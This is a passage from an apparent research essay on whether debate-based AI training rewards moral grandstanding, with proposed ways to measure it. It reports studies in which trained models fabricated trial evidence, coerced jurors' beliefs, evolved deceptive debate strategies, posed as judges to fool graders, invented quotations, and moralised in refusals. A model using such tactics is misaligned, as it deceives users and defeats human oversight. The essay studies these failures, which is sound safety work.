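| Figures in posts that the source lacked | Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| | Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
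| Posts encouraging unsafe acts | Qwen | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| | Llama | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% |

Populist language is the closest of these to moral display. GPT-4o checked for charged phrases such as "fight for the people", which presents the speaker as the people's champion, but also "the system is broken", which doesn't praise anyone. In one example, the untrained model called a candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution". The trained model said the candidate was running to "stand strong against the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The second version is much closer to ramping up, since it turns a vague compliment into an accusation.

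The effects are smaller than the study's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 12.5% more populist language, but these figures come from different models. The vote gain was Llama's, and the Qwen model whose populist language rose by 12.5% gained 2.4 percentage points of the vote. That 12.5% is a relative increase, from 26.7% to 30.0% of speeches. With about a thousand speeches in each group, the 3.3-point difference is about 1.7 standard errors if the groups are independent, so on its own it could be due to chance.

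The consistency of the result is more persuasive than its size. El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second audience of voters, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language increased in all eight combinations of model, training method and audience, by an average of 9.8% with the first audience and 19.3% with the second. Misleading sales pitches also increased on average with both audiences. The other harms did not increase as consistently. With the second audience, speeches contained no more unsupported figures on average than before training, and posts encouraging unsafe acts became slightly less common.

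El and Zou report a standard deviation for each increase, such as 3.9 for Qwen's 12.5% increase and 1.5 for Llama's 6.2% increase. These standard deviations come from running the GPT-4o check three times, so they measure how consistently GPT-4o labelled the speeches, but not how much the results would vary if somebody trained the models again.

This training was roughly one round of the selection example, because it kept the winner of each pair and the models went through the winning texts once. By the formula above, populist speeches would have to win about 58% of their contests against other speeches to produce Qwen's rise from 26.7% to 30.0% in one round, and about 56% to produce Llama's rise from 23.0% to 25.0%. The comparison is crude, because a model can exaggerate or miss what the winning speeches have in common, but the increases are about what a fairly weak preference among the voters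 would produce. One round isn't enough to tell whether populism would keep rising over further rounds.

Real people somewhat agreed with the simulated customers, preferring the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). These choices came from 38 people judging 49 products between them, so they are weaker evidence than 925 independent choices would be. El and Zou didn't test the campaign speeches on real people, and those speeches matter more here.

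### Training against a juror

A debate judge decides whether a claim is right, which is closer to a juror's task than a voter's. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small Qwen models as prosecutors, using more than a thousand criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three speeches. After each speech, an AI juror estimated the probability that the defendant was guilty. The prosecutor's reward was the total rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The prosecutor had instructions to be honest.

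Training made the prosecutors much more persuasive. With a stubborn juror who began at a 10% probability of guilt, the smaller model raised that estimate by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 afterwards. Its invented claims also rose, from about one per trial to more than six. In a theft case from this collection of court records, which ends in 1913, before surveillance cameras existed, a trained prosecutor invented a written confession and surveillance footage from a pub.

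The prosecutors also increasingly told the juror what to conclude, which Wei and colleagues call belief coercion. One said that the probability of guilt was at least 98% and that there was "no possible room for error". This is close to a grandstander's claim that the answer is self-evident.

To find out what the juror responded to, the researchers analysed 8,800 trials and 42 persuasion strategies, allowing for some cases being easier to win. The strategies most strongly associated with a high final probability of guilt included distorting the evidence, inventing it and dictating the conclusion, but also appealing to logic. The reward did not distinguish between these strategies, so the models could learn whichever worked and was easy to find.

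Dishonesty was more common when the juror was harder to convince. By the end of training, prosecutors who faced the stubborn juror invented evidence in nearly every trial, compared with 73% of trials for those who faced a neutral one. This matters for moral debates because honest arguments often leave the judge undecided. The disagreement in the ventilator case is largely about values, so a debater has less to gain from inventing facts and might turn instead to moral display, which a judge can't check against a list of evidence. This is conjecture, because the trials only involved questions of fact and Wei and colleagues didn't report on moral display.

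Their prosecutors also faced no defence lawyer. An opponent could make a large difference. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate makes models less likely to earn rewards by tricks.

### Selection among opposing debaters

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, selected debating strategies by their success against opponents. Each strategy was a short instruction to a language model, and the researchers began with 35 of them in seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. According to one of the emotional instructions, the debater's father had died the day before. The full text of one of the deceptive instructions was "You lie".

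Two debaters read a short story and defended different answers to a question about it, and an AI judge that hadn't read the story chose between them. Across debates, each strategy argued for both right and wrong answers and spoke both first and second. In every generation the researchers dropped the less successful half of each family and had a language model write new variants of the rest, except in a family of deliberately inept strategies, where they kept the worst as a control.

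In the run the researchers describe in detail, the rational strategies improved fastest and led for most of the 20 generations, but deception overtook them in the last two. A shorter experiment could therefore have given the reassuring impression that the judge rewarded reason above all. They conclude that trainers shouldn't reward persuasion alone, because doing so can encourage deception.

The tournament couldn't show whether moral display would spread, because every family kept its own places from one generation to the next, so the emotional strategies could neither take over nor die out, however well or badly they did. Emotional appeal is also broader than moral display. A debater who mentions a dead father, for example, is asking for sympathy more than for moral respect.

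Selection by the judge's approval also seems to have done some good. Strategies with higher ratings led the judge to the right answer more often, with a correlation of 0.89. That figure comes from a run with only ten questions, and it covers all the families, so the inept strategies may have inflated it. Reedi and colleagues could calculate it only because the questions about the stories had correct answers. The ventilator case has no answer key that a trainer could use to check whether a debater that wins more often is making better arguments or only more impressive ones.

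## The case that a debate would discourage grandstanding

Neither the model that judged its own moral arguments nor the prosecutors in the Old Bailey trials had an opponent. In a debate, a second system is rewarded for defeating the first, which gives it an incentive to point out empty or inflated claims to the judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes the supporting experiments, in which debaters helped a limited judge classify images by revealing information about them.

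Moral display need not contain a lie. For debate to discourage it, an opponent also has to find it easy to deflate.

### What an opponent can do about display

When the debater in the ventilator case says it is appalled that anyone would put a price on a grandmother's life, its opponent can reply that nobody has mentioned a price and that the younger patient's life matters too. If the judge agrees, the first debater has wasted its words and looks evasive.

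Suppose grandstanding raises a debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points if nobody answers it, but lowers it by 10 if the opponent successfully challenges it. Grandstanding then improves the debater's chances on average only if the opponent successfully challenges it less than a third of the time.

An opponent can best challenge a moral display when it rests on a factual claim, because the opponent can ask who was harmed or which facts justify a harsher penalty. Sometimes the debaters agree on the facts but disagree about how much they matter, and then no survival statistic can show that the outrage is excessive. The opponent can still look for inconsistency, for instance by asking why the outrage doesn't extend to the patient who would go without the ventilator.

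The opponent could instead accuse the first debater of using a dying woman to look compassionate. That accusation is also moral display, because it presents the accuser as the one who really respects the patient. The first debater will probably return the charge, as Tosi and Warmke warn, and the judge then watches two systems compete over whose concern is purer. Flowerree and Satta would have the opponent answer the reasons and ignore the motive, but a debater in training will learn to do that only if it wins more verdicts than making accusations does.

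### Debates with checkable answers

Most debate experiments use questions with known answers, so that researchers can tell whether the judge was right. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a model to debate questions about short stories. The starting version, which had learned only from examples, won 31% of its debates against other versions, and the fully trained one won 67%. The debaters' skills also transferred better to an unfamiliar judge than those of models trained to argue without an opponent. This suggests that having an opponent encourages arguments with broader appeal rather than tricks that suit one judge.

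The best evidence that an opponent can keep a debater honest comes from mathematics. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model to play both a solver, which wrote a solution, and a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model judged the answer eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

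A solver trained without a critic learned to fool the judge by using authoritative language and inserting remarks in which it posed as the judge or the critic. Less than a third of the way through training, it was doing this about 90% of the time. These tricks resembled the Old Bailey prosecutors' habit of telling the juror what to conclude. The judge became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and the solver's accuracy fell. A solver trained with a critic didn't develop these habits. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed close to that peak. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

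But the critic also learned tricks. Without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing long criticisms, which the judge favoured. With a limit of 150 words, it sometimes used bold type and emphatic language. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations. When they then let the solver reply, the solver used capital letters and accused the critic of misconduct. The weakened judge still did better with the reply than without it, so a debate can improve the verdicts even when it makes the debaters behave worse.

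The judge in this experiment could recover by checking the mathematics. The researchers expect that in subjective debates a judge would find it harder to tell sound reasoning from arguments that are merely persuasive or flattering.

Elasky and colleagues examined when a critic helps a judge, using programming problems and abstract puzzles. They didn't train the models. The critic clearly improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, mostly by making the judge accept fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked far fewer claims once a critic had spoken. It summarised the criticism as testimony instead of verifying it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result is a reason for caution about moral debates, because a judge has very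 little to verify when a critic says that its opponent's outrage is excessive.

Two other experiments tested judges who might already be mistaken. In Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used little-known developments in science and technology. Both experiments compared a debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer half the time. The table shows how often judges were right before and after.

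| Questions | Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | People | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Science and technology | People | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Science and technology | GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | not tested |
| Science and technology | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 84.4% → 76.6% |

People became more accurate after hearing both sides, but not after hearing one adviser. In the COVID-19 experiment, people with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with an adviser. Hearing the opponent seems to have helped them keep their correct answers. The results for science and technology are less impressive, since guessing would have been right half the time.

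AI judges benefited less reliably. Claude Sonnet 4's drop after debates could be due to chance, but Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. This matters because AI judges are much cheaper than people, so developers are likely to use them for most training.

The COVID-19 claims were controversial, but the researchers could still check them against scientific articles. It is a factual question whether surgical masks block more particles than cloth ones, but whether a government should make people wear masks depends partly on values.

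### Debates about values

Carro and colleagues held debates on moral dilemmas and other contested questions that had no answer key. Their AI judge mostly favoured the same side of a question whoever was arguing for it. When the debaters spoke simultaneously, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question, from debates between different models with the sides and the order of the arguments swapped. On average, 84.5% of the verdicts on a question agreed.

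Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge largely followed its prior beliefs. One side may also have had the better case, since some of the dilemmas were not very ambiguous. Either would make both moral display and good arguments less likely to change the verdict. The verdicts that display does change may still be enough for training to reinforce it, since by the selection argument display can spread even if it changes only one verdict in a hundred.

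A judge's prior beliefs can also make an opponent's corrections less effective. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gave Claude Sonnet 4 either a true or a false belief about each topic before the debate. After the debate, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true but fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false, although one debater had argued for the truth. A judge that already shares a debater's moral outlook may likewise dismiss objections to that debater's outrage.

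When Carro and colleagues' debaters took turns, the judge also favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing of models. The second speaker can expose an inflated claim or make a more extreme one, as Cal did in answering Biff about the senator, and nobody can reply to its last turn. Simultaneous turns remove this advantage within a round, though both debaters can still escalate in the next.

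The same experiment gives some reason to doubt that winning arguments are the best ones. Models argued more persuasively for their own earlier views, but when a different AI model compared their arguments without seeing the debates, it found the arguments against those views clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues didn't measure moral display, so their results don't show whether either AI model rewarded it.

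### Lost space and copied displays

Display also takes space away from argument. The debaters in the science and technology experiment had 100 words a turn, so a debater that used 25 of them on its feelings would have had only 75 left for its argument. The limit discourages display only if the debater has something better to say, because a debater that has run out of good reasons loses nothing by filling the space with outrage. It also does little to discourage a single word such as "shameful", which takes up almost no space.

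Debaters may also lose less by grandstanding as a debate goes on. Elasky and colleagues found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge's accuracy, because nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening criticism. If moral debates are similar, debaters could fill their later turns with display without giving up much useful argument. Shorter turns would force them to give up more argument for the same amount of display, but the DeepMind researchers point out that tight limits also prevent a critic from explaining subtle errors. Debaters on a moral question might cut their qualifications before they cut their expressions of outrage.

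Another argument is that moral display stops being an advantage once both sides use it. If both debaters say they are heartbroken for the patients, the judge can't prefer either for its compassion. But each may still have a reason to continue. Suppose display raises a debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, and the lost space lowers it by 2. The table shows the debater's resulting chance of winning.

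| | Opponent argues plainly | Opponent uses display |
|---|---|---|
| Debater argues plainly | 50% | 47% |
| Debater uses display | 53% | 50% |

Using display raises a debater's chances of winning by 3 points, whatever its opponent does. Both debaters therefore use it, and each wins half the time, as they would if both argued plainly. The judge is no longer biased but has to read a worse debate. If the lost space reduced a debater's chances by 6 points instead of 2, display would lower them by 1 point overall, and both would argue plainly. So copying removes the advantage of display, but debaters stop using it only if the lost space hurts their chances more than the display helps.

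Copying doesn't remove the bias if one side of the question is easier to moralise about, much as higher awards were easier to argue for in Sunstein's jury experiments. Suppose display is worth 5 points to a debater arguing that the senator should be prosecuted, but only 1 point to one arguing for censure. If both use it, the case for prosecution still gains a net 4 points. Trainers can make the contest fair to the debaters by having each argue both sides equally often, but the judge would still lean towards prosecution.

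### How judges react to moralising

Grandstanding would also backfire if judges found it tiresome. The largest body of relevant evidence is about models refusing requests. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) used almost 50,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same request. Pasch also had two AI judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, compare the same answers.

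Refusals that cited ethics won 8% of their comparisons when users judged, 31% when GPT-4o judged and 27% when Llama judged. However, the AI judges declared fewer ties, which raised their figures for every kind of answer. The next table excludes ties and gives each kind of answer's win rate in the remaining comparisons.

| Kind of answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 52% | 51% | 52% |
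| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 53% | 50% | 50% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Refusal on technical grounds | 26% | 31% | 27% |

Users disliked ethical refusals more than technical ones, such as a model saying it has no access to live data. Both AI judges favoured the ethical ones. Pasch suggests this is because developers train models to value safety, so the models treat an ethical refusal as a sign of good behaviour. Both judges are old models, and newer ones may judge differently.

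Users might have been reacting to the lack of help more than to the moral tone. Both kinds of refusal leave the user without an answer, but people may be more forgiving when a model can't help than when it won't. In Pasch (2025), *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, users were more tolerant of refusals when the request was clearly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and relevant to the request. *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), cites similar findings from other user studies. In one, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), people preferred general information without the dangerous details to a flat refusal.

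Debaters don't refuse to argue, so answers with an ethical disclaimer are a closer comparison than refusals. Users liked these answers about as much as ordinary ones. When Pasch adjusted for length and other features, the disclaimers lowered an answer's chance of winning by about 6 percentage points with users, 5 with GPT-4o and 11 with Llama. If moral remarks in a debate had a similar effect, they would modestly reduce a debater's chance of winning with any of these judges. But a disclaimer is usually a warning, which displays the speaker's virtue less than outrage does.

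The target of the criticism probably matters too. An ethical refusal implies that the user has asked for something wrong, and people resent do-gooders who seem to look down on them. A debater usually criticises its opponent, so the judge has less reason to take offence. The debater would take a bigger risk by saying that anyone who hesitates over the ventilator must be heartless, because the judge may be hesitating.

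Some people dislike emotion from a machine. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), participants commented on a chatbot that questioned their decisions, such as a decision not to vote. One was annoyed that it was "trying so hard to convey a human emotion" instead of giving useful information. Others found its tone rude, and some felt guilty and uncomfortable. These are individual reactions, but they suggest that emotion that would look sincere from a person can look ridiculous from a chatbot.

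AI judges may also ignore emotional appeals that move people. *Judge AI* (2026) reports that legally irrelevant sympathy influenced human judges but not AI models, whose decisions were more like those of law students. This seems to conflict with Shaw and colleagues' finding that emotional context shifts models' moral judgments. The results may differ because models can apply a rule in legal cases, while moral dilemmas often don't provide one.

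### Developers' guidance against moralising

Developers have published guidance that should make their models less inclined to moralise. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, warn Anthropic's model against being preachy or moralising and say that the document plays a crucial role in its training. OpenAI (2025) says that its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, keeps as many instructions as possible easy to override, partly to "avoid being paternalistic".

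Models still moralise when they refuse. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models from six families, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Most of the models usually justified their refusals by saying the request was harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong, rather than by citing their own rules or limitations. The refusals were often "strongly morally evaluative". Li and colleagues worry that this could shame or provoke users, but they didn't test how users reacted. Some moral judgment is hard to avoid when someone asks for help with a crime.

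Such guidance could delay the spread of moral display by making it rarer at the start of debate training, but the guidance may not hold up if moral display wins debates. The Model Spec allows context to override some of its defaults, so a model can swear when a user asks it to play a realistic pirate. An instruction to win a debate with persuasive rhetoric might also override a model's usual restraint.

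Training can also override an explicit instruction. The DeepMind researchers told one version of their critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious flaws. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, and it quibbled over the wording of problems as much as a critic told to attack. Anthropic's guidance may be more durable because the company trains its model on it, but rewards for winning would still work against that guidance wherever judges favor moral display.

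### Training with one judge and arguing before another

If AI judges tolerate moralising more than people do, a debater trained on their verdicts could be too preachy for human judges. Suppose an argument that moralises beats one that doesn't 55% of the time before an AI judge, but only 45% of the time before a person. Training on the AI judge's verdicts would make the debater moralise more, even though people prefer arguments that don't.

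The effect of moralising on people's verdicts would depend on the opponent. Two copies of the same debater would probably moralise about equally, so neither would lose much by it, though the judges would have more moralising to read. Against a plainer opponent, the preachy debater would lose some cases in which it had the better argument, because a judge who dislikes sermons could reject a correct answer over how the debater defended it.

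Trainers could mix in verdicts from people. If people gave 10% of the verdicts in this example, arguments with moral display would still win 54% of the time, so training would still favour them. People would have to give half the verdicts to remove the advantage, which would be expensive. It would be cheaper to choose an AI judge that responds to moral display more as people do.

Conversely, a debater that learned from people might appeal to sympathy, which influenced the human judges in *Judge AI* but would be wasted on an AI judge that ignores it.

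A panel of AI judges could help discourage grandstanding if its members have different biases. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, discussing a debate raised the accuracy of seven judges drawn from different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, while seven copies of one model didn't improve. Copies would presumably share any bias toward moral display, and even different models could share it if their developers had all trained them to value sounding ethical.

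## How to test whether moral display wins debates

Both cases depend on how judges respond to the same argument with and without moral display, and on how much an opponent's reply changes that response. To measure both, researchers need to count moral display in a transcript and compare arguments that differ only in moral display.

### What to count

Five markers cover most forms of grandstanding that could appear in a debate between two speakers. The examples come from an imagined debate over the ventilator.

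| Marker | Example | What a coder needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's own virtue | "I have always stood up for the elderly." | The turn |
| Outrage | "It sickens me that anyone would suggest this." | The turn |
| Self-evidence | "No decent person could disagree." | The turn |
| Severity beyond the evidence | Calling the other side's choice "murder" | The turn and the agreed facts |
| A newly asserted moral problem | "Even asking the patients' ages is an insult." | The turn, the question and all earlier turns |

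For the first marker, researchers can borrow from the coding rules in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026). Under these rules, a message counts as an appeal to credibility if the speaker presents herself as expert, experienced, high-status or morally reliable, but not if she only cites other people's expertise. Of these self-presentations, only the claim to be morally reliable is moral display.

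People can code appeals to character fairly consistently. Gajewska, Konat and colleagues (2024), in *Ethos and Pathos in Online Group Discussions*, had annotators mark sentences that supported or attacked someone's character in five collections of Reddit and Twitter discussions. Agreement ranged from 0.55 to 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement. But open self-praise may be rare. In an earlier study they cite, writers built up their own character in only 4% of cases. At that rate, 500 turns would contain about 20 examples, so researchers need long transcripts to notice a change.

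Brady and colleagues defined outrage for their annotators as a response to a perceived violation of one's morals that involves emotions such as anger, disgust or contempt and leads the person to blame somebody or want them punished. Their outrage classifier correlated only weakly (0.11) with a program that detects negative feeling in general, so an ordinary sentiment tool can't replace it. Coders should also judge the wording rather than guess how strongly the speaker feels, because observers on Twitter saw more outrage in posts than the posts' authors reported.

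Two groups of coders rate severity. The first reads only the agreed facts and rates, from 0 to 10, how serious a wrong each choice would be. The second uses the same scale to rate how serious the debater says it is. If the first group rates a choice 4 and the second rates the debater's claim 9, the excess is 5. People will disagree about the first rating, but it stays the same throughout training, so a rise in the excess doesn't depend on whether that rating is right.

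Newly raised moral problems are the hardest to interpret, because pointing out a wrong that everyone else missed can be an excellent argument. Coders can count these problems without deciding whether they are real, and people with different moral views can then say which ones they accept. If debaters were trumping up moral problems, the number that hardly anyone accepts would grow.

### What existing tools can detect

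The closest existing resource is *The Moralization Corpus*, which Becker, Sommer and colleagues published in December 2025. It contains 11,503 short German passages from seven kinds of text, including parliamentary debates, newspaper commentaries and court reports. They define a moralization as a passage that uses a moral value to justify a stated or implied demand. Their annotators marked the value, the demand and the people involved, such as whoever makes the demand and whoever would benefit from it. When two annotators independently judged whether passages were moralizations, their agreement had a kappa of 0.71.

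Becker and colleagues then gave the task to five language models, using seven versions of the instructions. The best combination was right about 80% of the time, with a macro F1 score (the average of its scores on the two labels, where 1 is perfect) of 0.78. Detailed instructions helped more than examples. The models also found moralization too readily. In 150 passages labelled by both people and models, the models found it in 59%, compared with 38% on average for the more experienced annotators and 23% to 24% for student annotators.

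Even a perfect detector of moralization wouldn't detect moral display. The corpus includes the claim that everyone should stop eating meat because it causes animals unnecessary suffering. This claim is a moralization, but it isn't moral display because it isn't about the speaker. Almost every turn in a debate about the ventilator would also count as a moralization. The corpus is therefore more useful as a model for annotating debates than as a source of ready-made measurements.

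Counting moral words would be worse still. Every passage in the corpus contained at least one word from a list of about 3,000 that suggest morality, yet only 21% of the passages were moralizations. The figure was 45% in the part that experts rechecked most carefully, so even there most passages used moral words neutrally, for example to report that researchers had collected data on child poverty. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) describes a 140-word post that a word list classed as about authority because it contained "refuse" once. Word lists also miss moral talk that uses no moral words, such as "I can't believe that happened", an example from *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022).

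Trained classifiers detect moral language better than general language models do, but often only in the kind of text they learned from. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) compared language models with a smaller model trained for the task. The language models missed more than half of the posts that expressed loyalty or sanctity. The trained model did much better, but its F1 score for loyalty on Twitter fell from 0.70 to 0.54 when it was trained on Reddit instead of Twitter. *Less Is Moral* (Fu and Rizoiu, 2026) also describes poor transfer between subjects as a common weakness of such systems. Researchers should therefore hand-code several hundred debate turns, without knowing who won or how far the debaters' training had gone, and test any automatic detector against those labels.

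Detection errors also make a real change look smaller. Suppose a detector catches 80% of the turns that contain moral display and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. If the true share of turns with display doubles from 10% to 20%, the measured share rises only from 17% to 24%.

### The same argument with and without display

The nearest precedent for the central comparison is *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), in which two AI debaters accused different suspects in detective stories. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments in a style meant to exploit a bias, such as heavy jargon or logical fallacies. Each of 369 people judged one debate, and on average they moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The estimates for the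 four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but the study was too small to establish an effect for any one of them.

None of the four styles was moral display, and the method needs some changes to test it. One style, verbosity, added a supporting reason as well as words. Liu and colleagues also kept only those rewritten debates that moved at least one of six AI models towards the rewritten side and none away from it, which may have inflated the effect. Most importantly, they left the other side's text unchanged, so the opponent never responded to the new wording. A test of moral display should run each debate twice, once with the opponent's original reply and once with a reply written after the opponent has read the display. The difference between the two results would show how much the opponent's response to the display changes its effect.

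It is hard to add moral display to an argument without changing its reasons. *CLEAR* (2025) warns that a language model rewriting an argument may change its tone or even reverse its position. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that models told to change one feature of a text also change others, for instance by correcting typos. They recommend rewriting twice. A model adds display to a plain argument, then removes it from the result, and the judges see only the two rewrites. Because the model has rewritten both, its unintended changes should affect them equally.

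That works only if the unwanted changes are the same in both directions, and they may not be, because adding display lengthens a text and removing it shortens it. Researchers can control for length with a third version that replaces the display with neutral filler. If the plain argument is that the hospital promised to treat patients in order of arrival, the display version could add "I am ashamed that we even have to argue about this", and the filler version could add a sentence of the same length about when the patients arrived. Separate checkers should then list the reasons in each version and discard any set whose lists differ. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used two different models to score whether each rewrite had changed only its target, to avoid relying on one model.

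Each question then needs four arrangements, so that each side uses moral display half the time and speaks first half the time. If display makes no difference, the side using it will win half of its debates. Speaking order has to be balanced because Carro and colleagues' AI judge favoured the second speaker, whereas Liu and colleagues' human judges leaned towards the first. The human judges picked the real culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing him spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But each of the four stories had a fixed order, so some of that gap may come from differences between the stories.

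People and AI models should both judge the debates, since they can react differently to presentation. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five AI judges preferred formatted text to plain prose with the same content 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators preferred it 57% of the time on average.

The test should also allow for moral display that loses votes. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 AI models act as jurors and varied the emotional appeal in a defendant's statement while keeping the case the same. Emotional statements could hurt the defendant, because jurors might take them as a sign of guilt or inconsistency.

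### How many comparisons

Suppose display really wins 55% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

[(1.96√(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84√(0.55 × 0.45))/(0.55 − 0.5)]² ≈ 780

independent comparisons. Smaller effects need far more.

| True win rate of display | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 190 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |
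| 51% | about 19,600 |

The last row is a problem because, in the selection example, even a 51% win rate was enough for display to take over eventually. If an experiment with 780 comparisons found no preference for display, it would rule out a strong preference among judges, but not a small one that matters over a long training run.

Verdicts on the same debate are also not independent, because people who read the same text tend to agree. Suppose 39 people judge each of 20 debates. With a modest correlation of 0.05 between verdicts on the same debate, the 780 verdicts give about as much information as 780/(1 + 38 × 0.05), or about 270, independent ones. Asking one AI model the same question 39 times would give even less. It is better to use many questions with few verdicts on each, and to choose questions on which neither side usually wins, since moral display can't change a result that is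 already certain.

Each kind of judge needs its own 780 comparisons. Showing that moral display wins 55% of the time with AI judges but only 50% with people would take about 1,560 comparisons with each.

### Following the markers through training

If judges prefer moral display, training could increase it, but researchers still have to check whether it does. They can save copies of the debater at regular intervals during training and have each copy debate the same questions, none of which were used in training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tracked verbal habits in this way while training models to score well with a program that predicts human preferences. The share of a counselling model's replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. By the end of training, nearly all of a fiction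 model's stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Researchers should count markers of moral display per hundred words, because answers often grow longer during training, and should repeat the training several times to see how much the results vary.

Researchers could test whether the judge's reaction to moral display causes it to spread by training two sets of debaters. Both sets would learn from the same judge, who would read the first set's debates as written and neutral restatements of the second set's. If markers of display rise only in the first set, the judge's reaction to the wording is the cause. If they rise in both, display may be spreading because it tends to accompany better arguments.

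Ramping up needs a further check, because debaters could all exaggerate by a constant amount without responding to one another. Let x be the severity of the wrong that the opponent alleged in its last turn, and y the severity that the debater alleges in reply. A simple description is

y = a + βx.

If β is 0, the debater ignores the opponent's severity. If β is between 0 and 1, claims level off. With a = 2 and β = 0.5, for example, an opening claim of 3 is followed by claims of 3.5 and 3.75, and later claims never pass 4. If β is 1 and a is positive, claims climb until someone reaches the top of the scale.

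Researchers could estimate β from ordinary transcripts, much as Brady and colleagues related one day's outrage to the previous day's likes while controlling for the user's earlier outrage. But two debaters may both sound severe because the case is grave. Researchers would get more convincing evidence by writing a mild and a severe version of the opponent's last turn, with the same reasons in each, and giving the debater one at random. If the debater alleges graver wrongs after the severe version than after the mild one, it is responding to the severity itself.

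### Remedies and what they cost

A remedy should bring the win rate of the side using moral display back to 50% without making judges worse at recognising the better argument. Researchers can test whether judges have become worse at this by including debates in which one side's reasoning has a known gap.

The simplest remedy is to tell judges to ignore the speaker's character. Similar instructions have helped AI judges with other biases. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) reports that naming the bias in the instructions raised one model's accuracy from 51.0% to 74.8% in a test of undue deference to authority. But Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, found that judges can overcorrect. When two answers had the same content, GPT-5.5 preferred the one decorated with source labels 85.8% of the time. Strict instructions to ignore such decoration removed this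 preference but also made judges declare ties between answers that differed in quality. Told to put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the better answer 71.5% of the time and called the rest ties. Under the strictest instructions, which Zhao and colleagues included as a stress test, GPT-5.5 chose the better answer only 2% of the time. The better side of a moral debate often has a similarly moderate advantage, so a judge under strict instructions to ignore character may stop distinguishing good arguments from fair ones.

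People may find such an instruction hard to follow, because they first have to notice the display. Only 30% of Liu and colleagues' participants could say which side had used the manipulative style. Those who could were less likely to have voted for that side (48%, compared with 63% of the others). But they answered after giving their verdicts, so some may have suspected that side because they had voted against it.

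Restating both sides in neutral wording hides the moral display from the judge. Zhao and colleagues tried a version of this in which a model first recorded each answer's conclusion, how complete its support was and any unsupported claims, then compared the records. The three commercial models they tested, including GPT-5.5, chose the better answer 97% to 100% of the time with this method. It cost more than five times as much as a single judgment, and a mistake in the record carries over to the verdict.

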